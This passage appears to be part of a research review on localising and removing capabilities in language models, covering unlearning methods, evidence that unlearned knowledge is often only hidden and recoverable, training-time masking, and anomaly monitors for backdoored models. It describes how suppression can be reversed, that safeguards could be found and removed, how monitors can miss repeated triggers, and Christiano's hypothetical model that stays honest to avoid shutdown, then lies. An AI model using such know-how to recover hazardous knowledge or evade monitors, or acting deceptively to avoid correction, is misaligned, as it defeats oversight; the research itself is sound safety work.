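Pochinkov and Schoots compared neuron pruning with published task-vector results on GPT-2 Large. Pruning reduced toxic output from 3.5% to 0.3%, task-vector subtraction reduced it from 4.8% to 0.8%, and both raised perplexity by 0.5. Out of 1,000 generated comments, that is 3 toxic ones after pruning and 8 after subtraction. Because this difference is small and the starting rates differed, the comparison gives little evidence that either method is better.

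Cai and colleagues refined the subtraction by giving every parameter its own weight. On TOFU, they looked at the 30 parameters that a plain subtraction would raise the most. For most of these, the change pointed in the direction that also increases the loss on the retain set. They therefore multiplied each parameter's change by

|g_f| / (|g_f| + |g_r|)

where g_f and g_r are the gradients of the loss on the forget and retain sets. A parameter with gradients of 3 and 1 gets 75% of the original change. A second version squares the gradients, which raises this to 90% and separates the two groups of parameters more sharply.

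This is the same comparison that Kwon and colleagues make for directions and Pochinkov and Schoots make for neurons. Here it applies to individual weights, and gradients measure importance better than activations do because they account for the effect on the output. Cai and colleagues report consistent improvements over plain subtraction and, in many cases, better results than fine-tuning methods such as NPO. But plain subtraction is a weak baseline. In the TOFU experiment by Kwon and colleagues, it had a utility of 0.678, against 0.926 for AI Engram.

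In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) train a model directly to lose a capability. They add a rank-2 LoRA to the attention and MLP matrices and train it until the model no longer prefers right answers to wrong ones. For example, "bonjour" and "adios" should become equally likely as the French translation of "hello". Penalties keep the LoRA's output small on general text and its weights small and sparse. Fu and colleagues then take the size of the LoRA in each layer as an indication of where the capability lies.

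SCALPEL's results look very selective. On Llama-3.2-1B, it reduced accuracy by 20 to 43 percentage points on five tasks, while perplexity rose from 11.1 to at most 11.2. It also reduced common-sense reasoning in five other models, with up to 9 billion parameters, and changed little elsewhere. However, accuracy here means preferring the right answer to one particular wrong answer, so a model could fail that test and still be able to translate. The baselines were also weak, since Fu and colleagues used eight interpretability methods to pick components and then added noise to them. One of these baselines reduced accuracy by 38 points on a task about identifying people in a sentence, but raised perplexity to 104. The comparison shows that adding noise to important components is destructive, but not whether SCALPEL is better than RMU or NPO.

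The results don't really support Fu and colleagues' argument that capabilities occupy low-dimensional subspaces, which rests on the finding that LoRA ranks above 2 generally removed less of a capability. A rank-4 LoRA can represent any rank-2 LoRA by leaving its extra directions at zero, so a higher rank can only do worse if training fails to find the better solution. The experiments also kept the scaling factor at 16 and divided it by the rank, which made the update weaker at higher ranks for the same trained values. Fu and colleagues note that two dimensions need not be the only or smallest representation of a capability.

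### Finding a part and training an edit

The selectivity figures in the table come from different models and tests, so they illustrate each method but can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Example of selectivity | Data needed | Compute | Can a person read what it removes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective pruning | Code accuracy down 35%, general text down 5% | Forget and retain sets | Fits on one consumer graphics card | Hardly, because it removes thousands of unlabelled neurons |
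| AI Engram | Forgetting 0.963, utility 0.926 | Forget and retain sets | About 1/30 of iterative fine-tuning | Only which matrices change most |
| PISCES | Concept at 7.7%, related topics at 87.6% | Trained autoencoders and test questions for tuning | A tenth of RMU's on Llama, without the autoencoders | Yes, from the words each feature promotes |
| Loss curvature | Recitation at 3–16%, arithmetic at 66–74% | General text, with memorised passages to choose layers | Gradients on 20 million tokens | No labels for individual directions |
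| Plain task vector | Toxicity from 15.5% to 1.0%, perplexity up 33% | Forget set | One fine-tuning run | No |
| Per-parameter task vector | More selective than plain subtraction | Forget and retain sets | One fine-tuning run and two sets of gradients | Only each parameter's weighting |
| SCALPEL | Accuracy down 20–43 points, perplexity up by at most 0.1 | Right and wrong answers, general text | Repeated training of a small LoRA | Only which layers change most |

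The methods that need little compute often depend on preparation that needs a lot. PISCES takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ operations to erase one concept from Llama, against 1.1 × 10¹⁶ for RMU, and the total hardly grows with further concepts. But this assumes that someone has already trained an autoencoder for every layer. Collecting curvature statistics, another kind of preparation, takes about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations for a 7B model, by Gur-Arieh and colleagues' rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token.

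Neuron pruning, PISCES, the curvature edit and AI Engram all start from the model's existing weights, so a researcher can test what the selected part does on other text before editing it. With SCALPEL and task vectors, researchers first train a change to the weights and then describe that change as the location of a capability. This is much weaker evidence of where the capability is located, because a change can stop a behaviour without altering whatever produced it.

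Suppose a matrix writes the vector (2, 0) on a dangerous question, and the next layer triggers an answer if the first number is larger than the second. One edit could remove the part that writes (2, 0). Another could add a part that writes (0, 3), giving (2, 3), which also prevents the answer. Both are rank-one edits and look the same on a behavioural test, but only the first removes the original signal. Neither SCALPEL's loss nor RMU's favours one edit over the other.

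The distinction is somewhat blurry, because PISCES identifies an existing direction but then pushes it below zero, and AI Engram's parts depend on which datasets the researcher chooses. It still matters to a reviewer, because only PISCES lets a person see what it will remove and object beforehand, as the subcomponent labels did in the German experiment. Neuron pruning deletes about 10,000 neurons in a single 2% step on OPT-6.7B, which is too many to check by hand.

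For forgetting alone, the evidence favors weight removal over fine-tuning only modestly. PISCES outperformed RMU on one model and matched it on another, and AI Engram removed more of the target knowledge than NPO but preserved less of the model's utility. Weight removal has clearer advantages in compute and interpretability, provided that the autoencoders have already been trained. Anyone who can find the weights behind a dangerous ability could use the same techniques to find and remove a model's safeguards.

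### Does finding a fact help to change it?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the intuition that a model's knowledge should be edited where it is stored. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly, and located each one by causal tracing, the technique that Christensen and Smith used on GPT-2. Then they used ROME, the editing method from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, to insert a false answer, such as that a university in Madrid is in Sweden, at different layers.

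Edits did not work better in the layers with the strongest tracing results for a fact. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero in most other layers. Some layers were better for editing, whichever fact was involved. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

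ROME succeeded so often that there was little variation left to explain. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% in every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. On average, the choice of layer then explained only 58.5% of the variation. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. They got similar results when they measured how far edits spread to similar subjects, so tracing didn't help to avoid side effects either.

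Their explanation is that information about a fact builds up over many layers, and a strong edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Causal tracing shows where the activations carry the information, which can differ from where an intervention can successfully change the answer. The result also undermines a common argument in interpretability, that a successful edit proves the researcher found the right place. The same objection applies to SCALPEL's maps of capabilities and to any subcomponent identified only by its effect on one behaviour.

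Some later results suggest that location matters more for removal than for rewriting. In their erasure test, Hase and colleagues still trained a new update to make the right answer less likely, which could override the fact without deleting anything. Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit deletes existing directions, and performance fell most on the tasks that activated those directions most strongly. Kwon and colleagues found that AI Engram worked about as well when they edited only the attention query and key matrices and the MLP gate matrices, where W⁺ was relatively largest. Unlearning collapsed when they left those matrices out. In PISCES, erasure worked better when the features matched the concept more closely.

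Causal tracing also picks out whole layers. Each layer contains thousands of directions with unrelated functions, so even a correct result does little to narrow down which weights to change. Vigouroux and Sharkey removed "np" more cleanly with tPD than with a naive decomposition, which is evidence that finer localisation can help, though they tested one very simple behaviour in a small model. A direct test would repeat Hase and colleagues' comparison with subcomponents instead of layers, and check whether the subcomponents with the highest causal importance for a fact are also the best ones to edit.

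## Is a removed capability gone or only hidden?

A model that fails every question on a subject may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have it but not express it. The difference rarely shows in ordinary use, but it matters when someone can train the model further, as anyone can with openly released weights, or asks questions in a form the developers never tried. Fabien Roger argues in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* that real removal would help against misuse. If people worry that a model has memorised facts useful for building bioweapons, removing those facts from the weights ends that worry.

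Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by asking what the weights would have been if the fact had been different. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Imagine a second training run in which every text gave the wrong year, 1949. If unlearning really removes the fact, the two unlearned models should not differ in any way that depends on the year. In symbols,

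I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ the trained weights, U the unlearning procedure and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition only makes sense for facts that nobody could guess. It is also impractical to compute, since that would take many training runs with different answers, so Deeb and Roger use an indirect test.

### Retraining on some of the facts

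The test starts with a set of independent facts that unlearning was meant to remove, divided at random into two groups. A tester retrains the model on the first group and then measures its accuracy on the second. If unlearning only suppressed this kind of answer, retraining on the first group should undo the suppression and restore the second group too. If unlearning removed the facts, the model should relearn the first group but still fail on the second. The facts have to be independent because otherwise retraining on the first group could teach the model the second.

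Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B. They used the years of major 20th-century events, questions from MMLU, a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, and invented birthdays they first taught the model by fine-tuning. For each retraining run, they used 628 questions and held out 157. They unlearned the facts from plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that a model couldn't pass by forgetting only one format. The three main unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each tuned so that the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on material it should keep.

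The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, it was at least 88% with every method tested.

That figure somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing alone gets a quarter of the questions right. If the original model scored 60%, for instance, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%. The model would have recovered 28 of the 35 points above chance, or 80%. Even so, most of the knowledge was still there. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. When Deeb and Roger made RMU so aggressive that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining still recovered most of the years.

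On the invented birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods stayed below 35%. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so these two methods may have removed nearly everything. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They tried only one such dataset, but the result is a reason for caution about the good results of AI Engram and NPO on TOFU, because that benchmark's facts about invented authors also come from fine-tuning.

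To check that the test can detect hidden knowledge, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew where the knowledge was. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half, so the information had to be intact in the first half. Unlearning reduced accuracy on those birthdays to 35%, but retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

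A low recovery rate is weaker evidence that facts are gone than a high one is that they were hidden. If a model hid each fact in a different place, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. The test also doesn't suit skills, because someone who retrains a model on some Python can't avoid teaching it more Python. For skills, researchers usually measure how much training it takes to restore the original performance. Deeb and Roger object that this number means little because nobody knows how quickly a model without the hidden skill would have learned it.

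Removed information can sometimes be recovered without retraining. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports a controlled study in which models that seemed to have forgotten specific information on standard tests revealed it in response to changed questions and strategic prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports recovery in up to 84.3% of tests. For someone worried about misuse, this is more troubling than recovery through retraining, because prompting doesn't require access to the weights.

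### Inside the unlearned models

A relearning test shows that knowledge survived, but not how it was hidden. In work for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked for the mechanism in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They compared the neurons of the original model with those of public checkpoints (saved copies of models) to which other researchers had applied unlearning, using the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge, and that examining neurons helps to show how.

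The figures here come from a Chinese press account of the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). The study tested 23 unlearned checkpoints on 1,987 multiple-choice questions. In the usual test, where the model picks a letter from A to D, some checkpoints scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap also dropped the letters and compared the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each answer. In this test, 14 of the 23 checkpoints still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. A model with no knowledge of the subject would do so about a quarter of the time, or somewhat more often if the wording gave answers away.

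According to 凤凰网, the checkpoints hid the knowledge in two main ways. In some, including those that looked best on the usual test, text about cybersecurity works like a trigger that disrupts the model's internal computation. In the others, the right answer seems to emerge partway through the layers, and the model suppresses it shortly before the output. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, a method meant to resist later fine-tuning, all work this way. They raise the activations of neurons that are active on all kinds of text, typically by a factor of 3 to 50, and by up to several hundred with TAR.

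The strongest evidence comes from two interventions. In one, Shone and Dunlap took a few checkpoints and returned only a few dozen of each model's roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning. Some of the suppressed answers then ranked first again. This alone doesn't prove that the knowledge had been hidden, because restoring the neurons would also have brought the facts back if those neurons had stored them. But a few dozen neurons are unlikely to hold much of what a model knows about cybersecurity. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) reports that making a model get even a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

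The other intervention avoids this problem because it restores nothing from the original model. With two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, cybersecurity questions shift the model's activations in a common direction. When Shone and Dunlap removed that direction, the share of questions for which the model ranked the right answer first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. The answers must already have been in the model, since removing one direction can't add them. The starting shares are below half, so these checkpoints were presumably not among the 14 that still seemed to retain most answers. If so, comparing answer probabilities also underestimates how much knowledge survives.

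The trigger mechanism matches an earlier account in the 2024 post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, which describes RMU as flooding the activations with junk whenever the text is hazardous, much as its training objective would suggest. Removing the junk mostly restored the model's coherence and brought back a significant part, but not all, of its hazardous knowledge. Some of that knowledge may therefore have been erased rather than hidden.

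Fine-tuning finds such shortcuts because its objective rewards a change in the output, and blocking an answer is a smaller change than removing everything that produces it. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of thirteen unlearning methods, notes that weight-changing methods rely on the assumption that a model's answers to held-out questions adequately reflect what it still knows. Methods that intervene as the model runs, without changing its weights, may also suppress the output and leave the underlying representation intact.

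### Would deleted weights stay deleted?

The argument for parameter decomposition is that it can delete the part of a model that produces an answer, instead of blocking the answer later on. If fine-tuning has only added a part that blocks the answer, a little training on a few dangerous questions can shrink that part, which also brings back the answers to all the other dangerous questions. After a deletion, training would have to rebuild the part that produces the answer from examples.

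How much training that takes depends on what the deleted part did. A subcomponent can only write more or less of a single vector, so it could store one association, such as "np" after numpy, but could hardly supply a hundred different answers. If deleting one subcomponent removes a hundred facts, it probably controlled access to facts stored elsewhere.

A deleted switch may be easy to rebuild. Training on one example with input x changes a matrix by a multiple of gxᵀ, a rank-one matrix that reads along x, where g is the gradient of the loss at the matrix's output. If every question on the subject has a large component along V, training on a few of them could produce something close to the deleted UVᵀ, which would also switch on facts that were not in the training examples. A small edit may therefore be less durable than one that removes many parts.

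Bushnaq's German edit and PISCES also do more than delete, because their negative values push against the unwanted output. This resembles the suppression Shone and Dunlap found, but it acts on parts the model already used for the subject.

The decomposition experiments can't show how long such edits last. Vigouroux and Sharkey report no relearning test for their erasure of "np" and "pd", and Bushnaq reports none for German. One could easily run a small test by erasing both completions from the 12-layer model, retraining it on numpy alone and checking whether "pd" returns. A model can't learn from "np" that people abbreviate pandas as "pd", so a return of "pd" would be good evidence that the edit had only hidden it. If "pd" didn't return, that would be little evidence about larger bodies of knowledge. A fair comparison would put an ordinary LoRA through the same test.

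### Backup mechanisms

Even a clean deletion removes only the mechanism that the decomposition found. Networks sometimes have several mechanisms for the same task, and decomposition methods inherently tend to miss the redundant ones.

The method can miss a redundant mechanism because its penalty on causal importance favours explaining each output with as few parts as possible. Suppose two mechanisms each raise the score of the right token by 10 relative to its only competitor. With both, the model gives the right token a probability of almost exactly 1. With either one alone, the probability is 0.99995, and the KL divergence from the original prediction is about 0.00005. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by marking one mechanism as unnecessary, with almost no effect on the prediction. The adversarial search doesn't catch the omission, because ablating that mechanism does no harm while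 the other remains. If someone then deletes the mechanism that the method found, the missed one will keep the model's behaviour almost unchanged.

Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that this could undermine unlearning, which has to erase every instance of a fact. They note that the problem is also unsolved for full decompositions but may be worse for tPD, because any mechanism not needed for the target data ends up in the Δ component with everything else.

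A first attempt to measure the problem compares the effect of removing a subcomponent from the full model with the effect of removing it from a circuit containing only the active subcomponents. If a spare mechanism is hidden in Δ or among the inactive subcomponents, it can compensate in the full model but not in the circuit, so removal should do little damage in the full model and clear damage in the circuit. The test flagged subcomponents whose removal raised the KL divergence by less than 0.1 in the full model and more than 0.2 in the circuit.

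As a check, they trained a toy model with a built-in spare to copy a number from one position to the next using two attention layers. During training they randomly switched off one layer or the other, so each had to learn the whole task. The decomposition missed many of the attention subcomponents, and the test flagged them. On the language models, the test suggested the CSS decomposition had missed some spares, but the numpy and pandas decomposition of the 12-layer model seemed to have captured everything relevant.

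The good result for numpy is only mildly reassuring. The test works only when a backup mechanism compensates almost completely, so it applies to a small fraction of subcomponents and can't detect partial backups. On the numpy prompt, removal often did more damage in the full model than in the circuit, which makes the two numbers hard to compare. Deleting the numpy-specific parts suppressed "np" completely, which is better evidence because it wouldn't have happened if another mechanism had been ready to take over. But a mechanism too weak to produce "np" by itself could still help retraining restore the capability faster.

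A model probably has more ways to recall a fact about the world than to recall a three-token phrase. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* found that models recall facts through several paths. Deleting all of them could damage other knowledge. In one of the paper's examples, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the model recalls the name of the password cracker John the Ripper and when it recalls who wrote the fourth Gospel. Deleting that neuron to weaken the model's knowledge of hacking tools would also weaken its knowledge of the Bible. An editor has to remove enough paths to erase a fact without damaging others, and it isn't clear that this is possible for every fact.

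### Making knowledge removable during training

Developers can avoid much of this search by deciding before training what they may later want to remove from a model. Gradient routing (Cloud and colleagues, 2024) controls which weights each training example can change, so that unwanted knowledge collects in a known place. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improves on it with selective gradient masking (SGTM), which sets aside a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject and treats three kinds of training text differently.

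| Training text | What happens during training | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | The model runs normally, but training discards the gradients for all other weights | Only the set-aside weights |
| Labelled as harmless | The model runs with the set-aside weights at zero | Only the other weights |
| Unlabelled | Ordinary training | Both |

After training, the developer permanently sets the set-aside weights to zero. The training described in the second row prepares the model for this by teaching it to handle harmless text without those weights. VPD also relies on ablation during training, but it has to find parts that an existing model can do without, whereas SGTM trains the model to do without them. Backups are also less likely to form, because text labelled as the unwanted subject never changes the other weights.

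Unlabelled text could still put the knowledge in the wrong parameters, and in practice no labelling is perfect. Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage in a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. When 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled, the final model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage stayed at or below 2% even with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and fell steadily as model size rose from 8 to 64 million parameters.

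This seems to happen because the separation reinforces itself. Once the set-aside weights handle Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text also mostly changes those weights. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring gradients with the masking turned off.

A more realistic test of SGTM used a model with 254 million parameters and 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with biology as the target for removal. The researchers set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. They compared SGTM with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed articles classified as biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens, and the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

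At any given loss on general topics, SGTM had a higher loss on biology than either the weak or the strict filter, and it kept more knowledge of neighbouring sciences than the strict filter. Shilov and colleagues attribute this to biology that appears in articles with other labels. The weak filter lets the model learn this biology, the strict filter removes whole articles to avoid it, and SGTM lets the model learn the rest of the article while diverting much of the biology. SGTM also slowed the learning of everything else, equivalent to wasting about 5 or 6% of the training computation.

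They also plotted the loss for individual biology tokens and found that it had risen broadly, not just sharply on a few. This resolves a doubt left by the German experiment, in which the average loss matched random guessing but could have hidden many tokens that the model still predicted well.

For the relearning test, they fine-tuned every model on an equal mix of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on all of Wikipedia.

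| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model unlearned with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The filtered models show how long a model that was never trained on biology articles takes to learn the subject, which is the baseline Deeb and Roger found missing from tests of relearning speed. SGTM took as long as the better of the two filtered models. The full Wikipedia dataset contained about 137 million tokens of biology. SGTM needed roughly two thirds as much text to relearn the subject, and RMU's model needed about a tenth as much.

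The SGTM model may resist relearning partly because it is slightly worse overall, which would slow any learning. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models stopped early at the same general loss, its later relearning was much like that of the weakly filtered model. It would still be far more resistant than RMU.

These models are tiny, and biology on Wikipedia stands in for dangerous knowledge. The experiments measure loss because models this small are too weak for tests such as WMDP. Anthropic has since described a related method, GRAM, but has not tested it at frontier scale or used it in any Claude model. Its developers warn that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in July 2026, studies modules of dual-use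 knowledge that a developer can switch on or off. One training run could then provide a restricted model for the public and a complete one for, say, vetted biosecurity researchers.

### Filtering the data, or training a copy

Leaving dangerous text out of the training data is the simplest way to keep the knowledge out of the weights. O'Brien and colleagues studied this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which Shilov and colleagues cite as evidence that filtered models resist fine-tuning better than models that had the knowledge removed after training. This fits the table above. Frontier model developers increasingly filter their data.

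Filtering's weakness is its classifier, which has to judge an enormous amount of text with little compute. Shilov and colleagues report that the hazardous-biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous text, but it removed more than 8% of the training data, and only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. A looser classifier would discard less text but miss more of the hazardous material. In the Spanish experiment, filtering quickly became less effective at keeping the model ignorant once the filter missed even a small share of the text.

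O'Brien and colleagues observed that filtered models can still use dangerous information that someone supplies in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of models trained with SGTM. Subtracting a subcomponent wouldn't prevent this either, unless the edit also damaged the model's ability to reason about the subject.

Filtering and SGTM have to be applied before or during the original training. For models that already exist, Lee and colleagues (2025) proposed following unlearning with distillation, which trains a new network to imitate another network's outputs. If the new network starts from random weights, it copies none of the old model's weights, so knowledge that the old model holds but doesn't express can't transfer directly. The retrospective *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* describes unlearning's main appeal as saving computation while producing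 a model indistinguishable from one that never saw the data. Distillation gives up much of that saving for a better chance of producing such a model.

The quality of the original unlearning still matters, because distillation usually copies the probabilities of all tokens, not just the most likely one. Many of the checkpoints Shone and Dunlap examined failed the multiple-choice test but still gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. A new network trained to imitate such a model on cybersecurity text could learn some of those answers.

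## Can unusual component activity reveal abnormal behaviour?

Unlearning only works on knowledge that someone has thought to remove. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to catch unanticipated behaviour by having a monitor flag outputs that look ordinary but are produced in an unusual way.

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI alignment theory, set out the idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report the information it holds. Christiano's example is a model that predicts what security cameras in a vault will show. It might predict a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a robber will swap it for a fake between two frames. The predicted pictures would look the same in both cases, but the model should compute them in different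 ways.

Looking for unusual component activity differs from looking for unusual inputs. A model may process a bizarre prompt in the usual way, or process a harmless-looking one abnormally because it contains a hidden trigger. Christiano also hoped to catch a model that answers honestly throughout training to avoid being retrained or shut down, then starts lying once people rely on it. If the monitor flagged the first lie, the developers could shut the model down and retrain it. He concedes that this would be too late if even a brief shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

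Judging whether an output has its normal explanation requires a definition of "explanation". In 2022, ARC had no satisfactory definition and was looking for one in the mathematics of informal argument. A decomposition provides a cruder substitute, a list of the parts of the model needed to produce the output.

### How a component monitor would work

With VPD, the list for each token would contain the subcomponents with high causal importance. A monitor could use these lists as follows.

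1. Decompose the model on a broad range of text.
2. Collect inputs for which people trust both the model's answers and its reasons for giving them. Record which subcomponents the model needs at each token.
3. Estimate how often the model needs each subcomponent on these trusted inputs.
4. Score each new answer by adding −ln f for every subcomponent it needs, where f is that subcomponent's frequency. One that the model normally needs on a tenth of tokens adds 2.3, and one that it needs on a millionth adds 13.8.
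5. Raise an alarm if the score is higher than nearly all scores on trusted inputs held back for this purpose.
6. Investigate by reading the labels of the unexpected subcomponents, checking what other text activates them, and running the model again without them.

Because causal importance is a matter of degree, the monitor also needs a cut-off above which a subcomponent counts as needed. A value of 0.1 seems reasonable. Bushnaq and colleagues found that dropping every subcomponent below 0.1 raised the decomposed model's cross-entropy only from 2.94 to 2.95 nats. With this cut-off, the texts for which a given subcomponent was needed also had much more in common, judging by how easily a language model could spot an unrelated text among them.

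Nobody has published a test of a monitor that flags unusual activity in parameter components, so the case for one rests on argument and on experiments with related methods. A decomposition should help most in investigating what was flagged. Other detectors can also flag unusual activity, but an investigator with a decomposition could remove the suspicious component and see whether, for example, the model goes back to refusing a dangerous request.

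Lee Sharkey of Goodfire gives another argument in *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*. A model might deceive people in many situations, each with its own pattern of activations, which a sparse autoencoder might represent as many separate features. If the model used the same function each time, a parameter decomposition might isolate that function as one component that someone could monitor. It is still only a hope that larger models contain such a component. Nobody has found one, and deception may not depend on any single mechanism.

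### Ten false alarms per answer

A monitor that watches thousands of parts at every token has a great many chances to be wrong. Suppose it watches 10,000 subcomponents, and each raises a false alarm on one token in a million. An answer of 1,000 tokens then produces, on average,

10,000 × 1,000 × 0.000001 = 10 false alarms.

If each subcomponent misfired once in a million tokens, almost every normal answer would set off at least one alarm. To limit false alarms to one answer in a hundred, each subcomponent could misfire only once in a billion tokens, and confirming such a low rate would take billions of tokens of trusted text. The one-in-a-million assumption is not pessimistic, because VPD's threshold for counting a subcomponent as in use is just as low, so the model may need some ordinary subcomponents about that rarely.

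Pooled scores reduce the problem by combining the evidence from a whole answer before the monitor reports it. The simplest is the number of individual alarms. If normal answers averaged 10 independent alarms, only 0.35% would reach 20. A monitor that reported only answers with 20 or more alarms would catch about 98% of abnormal answers that averaged 30, but it would miss nearly all of those in which the abnormal mechanism added one alarm to the usual 10.

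Another option is to require the same subcomponent to raise an alarm on at least two tokens. Each subcomponent has about a one in two million chance of doing this in a normal answer, so all 10,000 would produce about one false alarm per 200 answers. This rule would suit detecting a mechanism that stays active throughout an answer, but it would miss one that acts on a single token.

These figures are too optimistic because alarms within an answer are not independent. An answer about an obscure card game may use the same rare subcomponent fifty times. Setting the threshold from real answers is safer. If a monitor scores 10,000 trusted answers and sets its threshold at the tenth-highest score, about one new answer in a thousand will exceed it, however strongly the alarms depend on each other. This holds only while new inputs resemble the trusted ones.

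*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports better detection when a method evaluates whole batches of test data rather than one input at a time. Scoring many answers together could reveal a model that regularly misbehaves on some task, but it is less useful if a single answer can do serious harm.

### Watching what fine-tuning changed

The closest thing to a working component monitor comes from *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025), which uses singular value decomposition to split the weight difference between a fine-tuned model and the original into rank-one parts. It keeps the 20 largest parts from two matrices in each layer (the attention output matrix and the second MLP matrix). While the model processes ordinary conversations, the monitor records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the model's activations and each part's write direction. It flags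 a new conversation if any token's similarity falls outside one of these ranges.

This is closer to monitoring subcomponent activation than to monitoring causal importance. The method also has pooling built in, because each range comes from the extremes of whole conversations. The false-alarm rate therefore applies to conversations, not tokens.

The false-alarm rate has a simple upper limit. If a new normal conversation joins n − 1 earlier ones, it has a 1/n chance of setting a new high along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 2t/n. Zhong and Raghunathan left out the last three layers, so a model with 32 layers would have 29 × 40 = 1,160 directions. After 45,000 conversations, the limit would be about 5%. The measured rates were all below 1%, probably in part because an odd conversation tends to set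 new highs or lows along several directions at once.

The monitor was tested on models with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. It needed no examples of the trigger. The ordinary conversations came from two public chat collections. In eight of nine setups, the monitor flagged at least 93% of the completions produced with the trigger. On five models with backdoors planted through reinforcement learning, it flagged between 98.7% and 100%. BEAT, a detector that doesn't look inside the model, flagged at most 32% on these five models at a 2% false-alarm rate.

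In the ninth setup, the monitor flagged only 27% of prompts and 67% of completions. Zhong and Raghunathan think this is because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary chats and would have widened the normal ranges. Training a similar model with rarer trigger words raised the figures to 53% and 70%, so common words are probably not the whole explanation. The monitor's success depends partly on how the attacker trained the backdoor. In an earlier version of the experiment, a poor training set left some models incoherent, and the monitor flagged only 38% of prompts for one type of trigger.

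Some backdoors started working properly only after about 250 training steps, but for two of the three trigger types the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt at step 100, presumably because the model was learning to recognise the trigger. This helps someone inspecting a model before release, but it also means that an alarm doesn't prove the model has done anything harmful.

The monitor can also help with investigation. On a model trained with RMU to unlearn hazardous knowledge, it flagged only 36% of completions on the unlearned topics. But when Zhong and Raghunathan took the directions it had identified and removed them from the activations, the model recovered 77% of its original performance on the biology questions and 39% on cybersecurity. Those directions evidently helped suppress the answers.

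To find out what directions mean, researchers passed a million conversations through three ordinary chat models and had GPT-5.1 describe what the most extreme conversations for each direction had in common. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 descriptions mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen also used emoji more often, in half of its answers to suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. With descriptions like these, an investigator could quickly see that an alarm is about emoji and not about weapons.

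Even a 0.5% false-alarm rate would give a service that handles a million conversations a day 5,000 false alarms to sort through daily. The published procedure also widens the normal range after each alarm, so the same trigger could pass unnoticed the second time unless someone removes flagged conversations from the record.

The results are good evidence that rank-one parts of weights can reveal unusual behaviour, but weaker evidence that decomposing a whole model would do so. Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones removes most of what the model does and leaves mainly what fine-tuning added. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied singular value decomposition to the fine-tuned weights directly, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. They wrote in a post that their method needs little compute but is much coarser than stochastic parameter decomposition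 and can't handle superposition. A learned decomposition might therefore work better on whole models, but no one has compared the two.

### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

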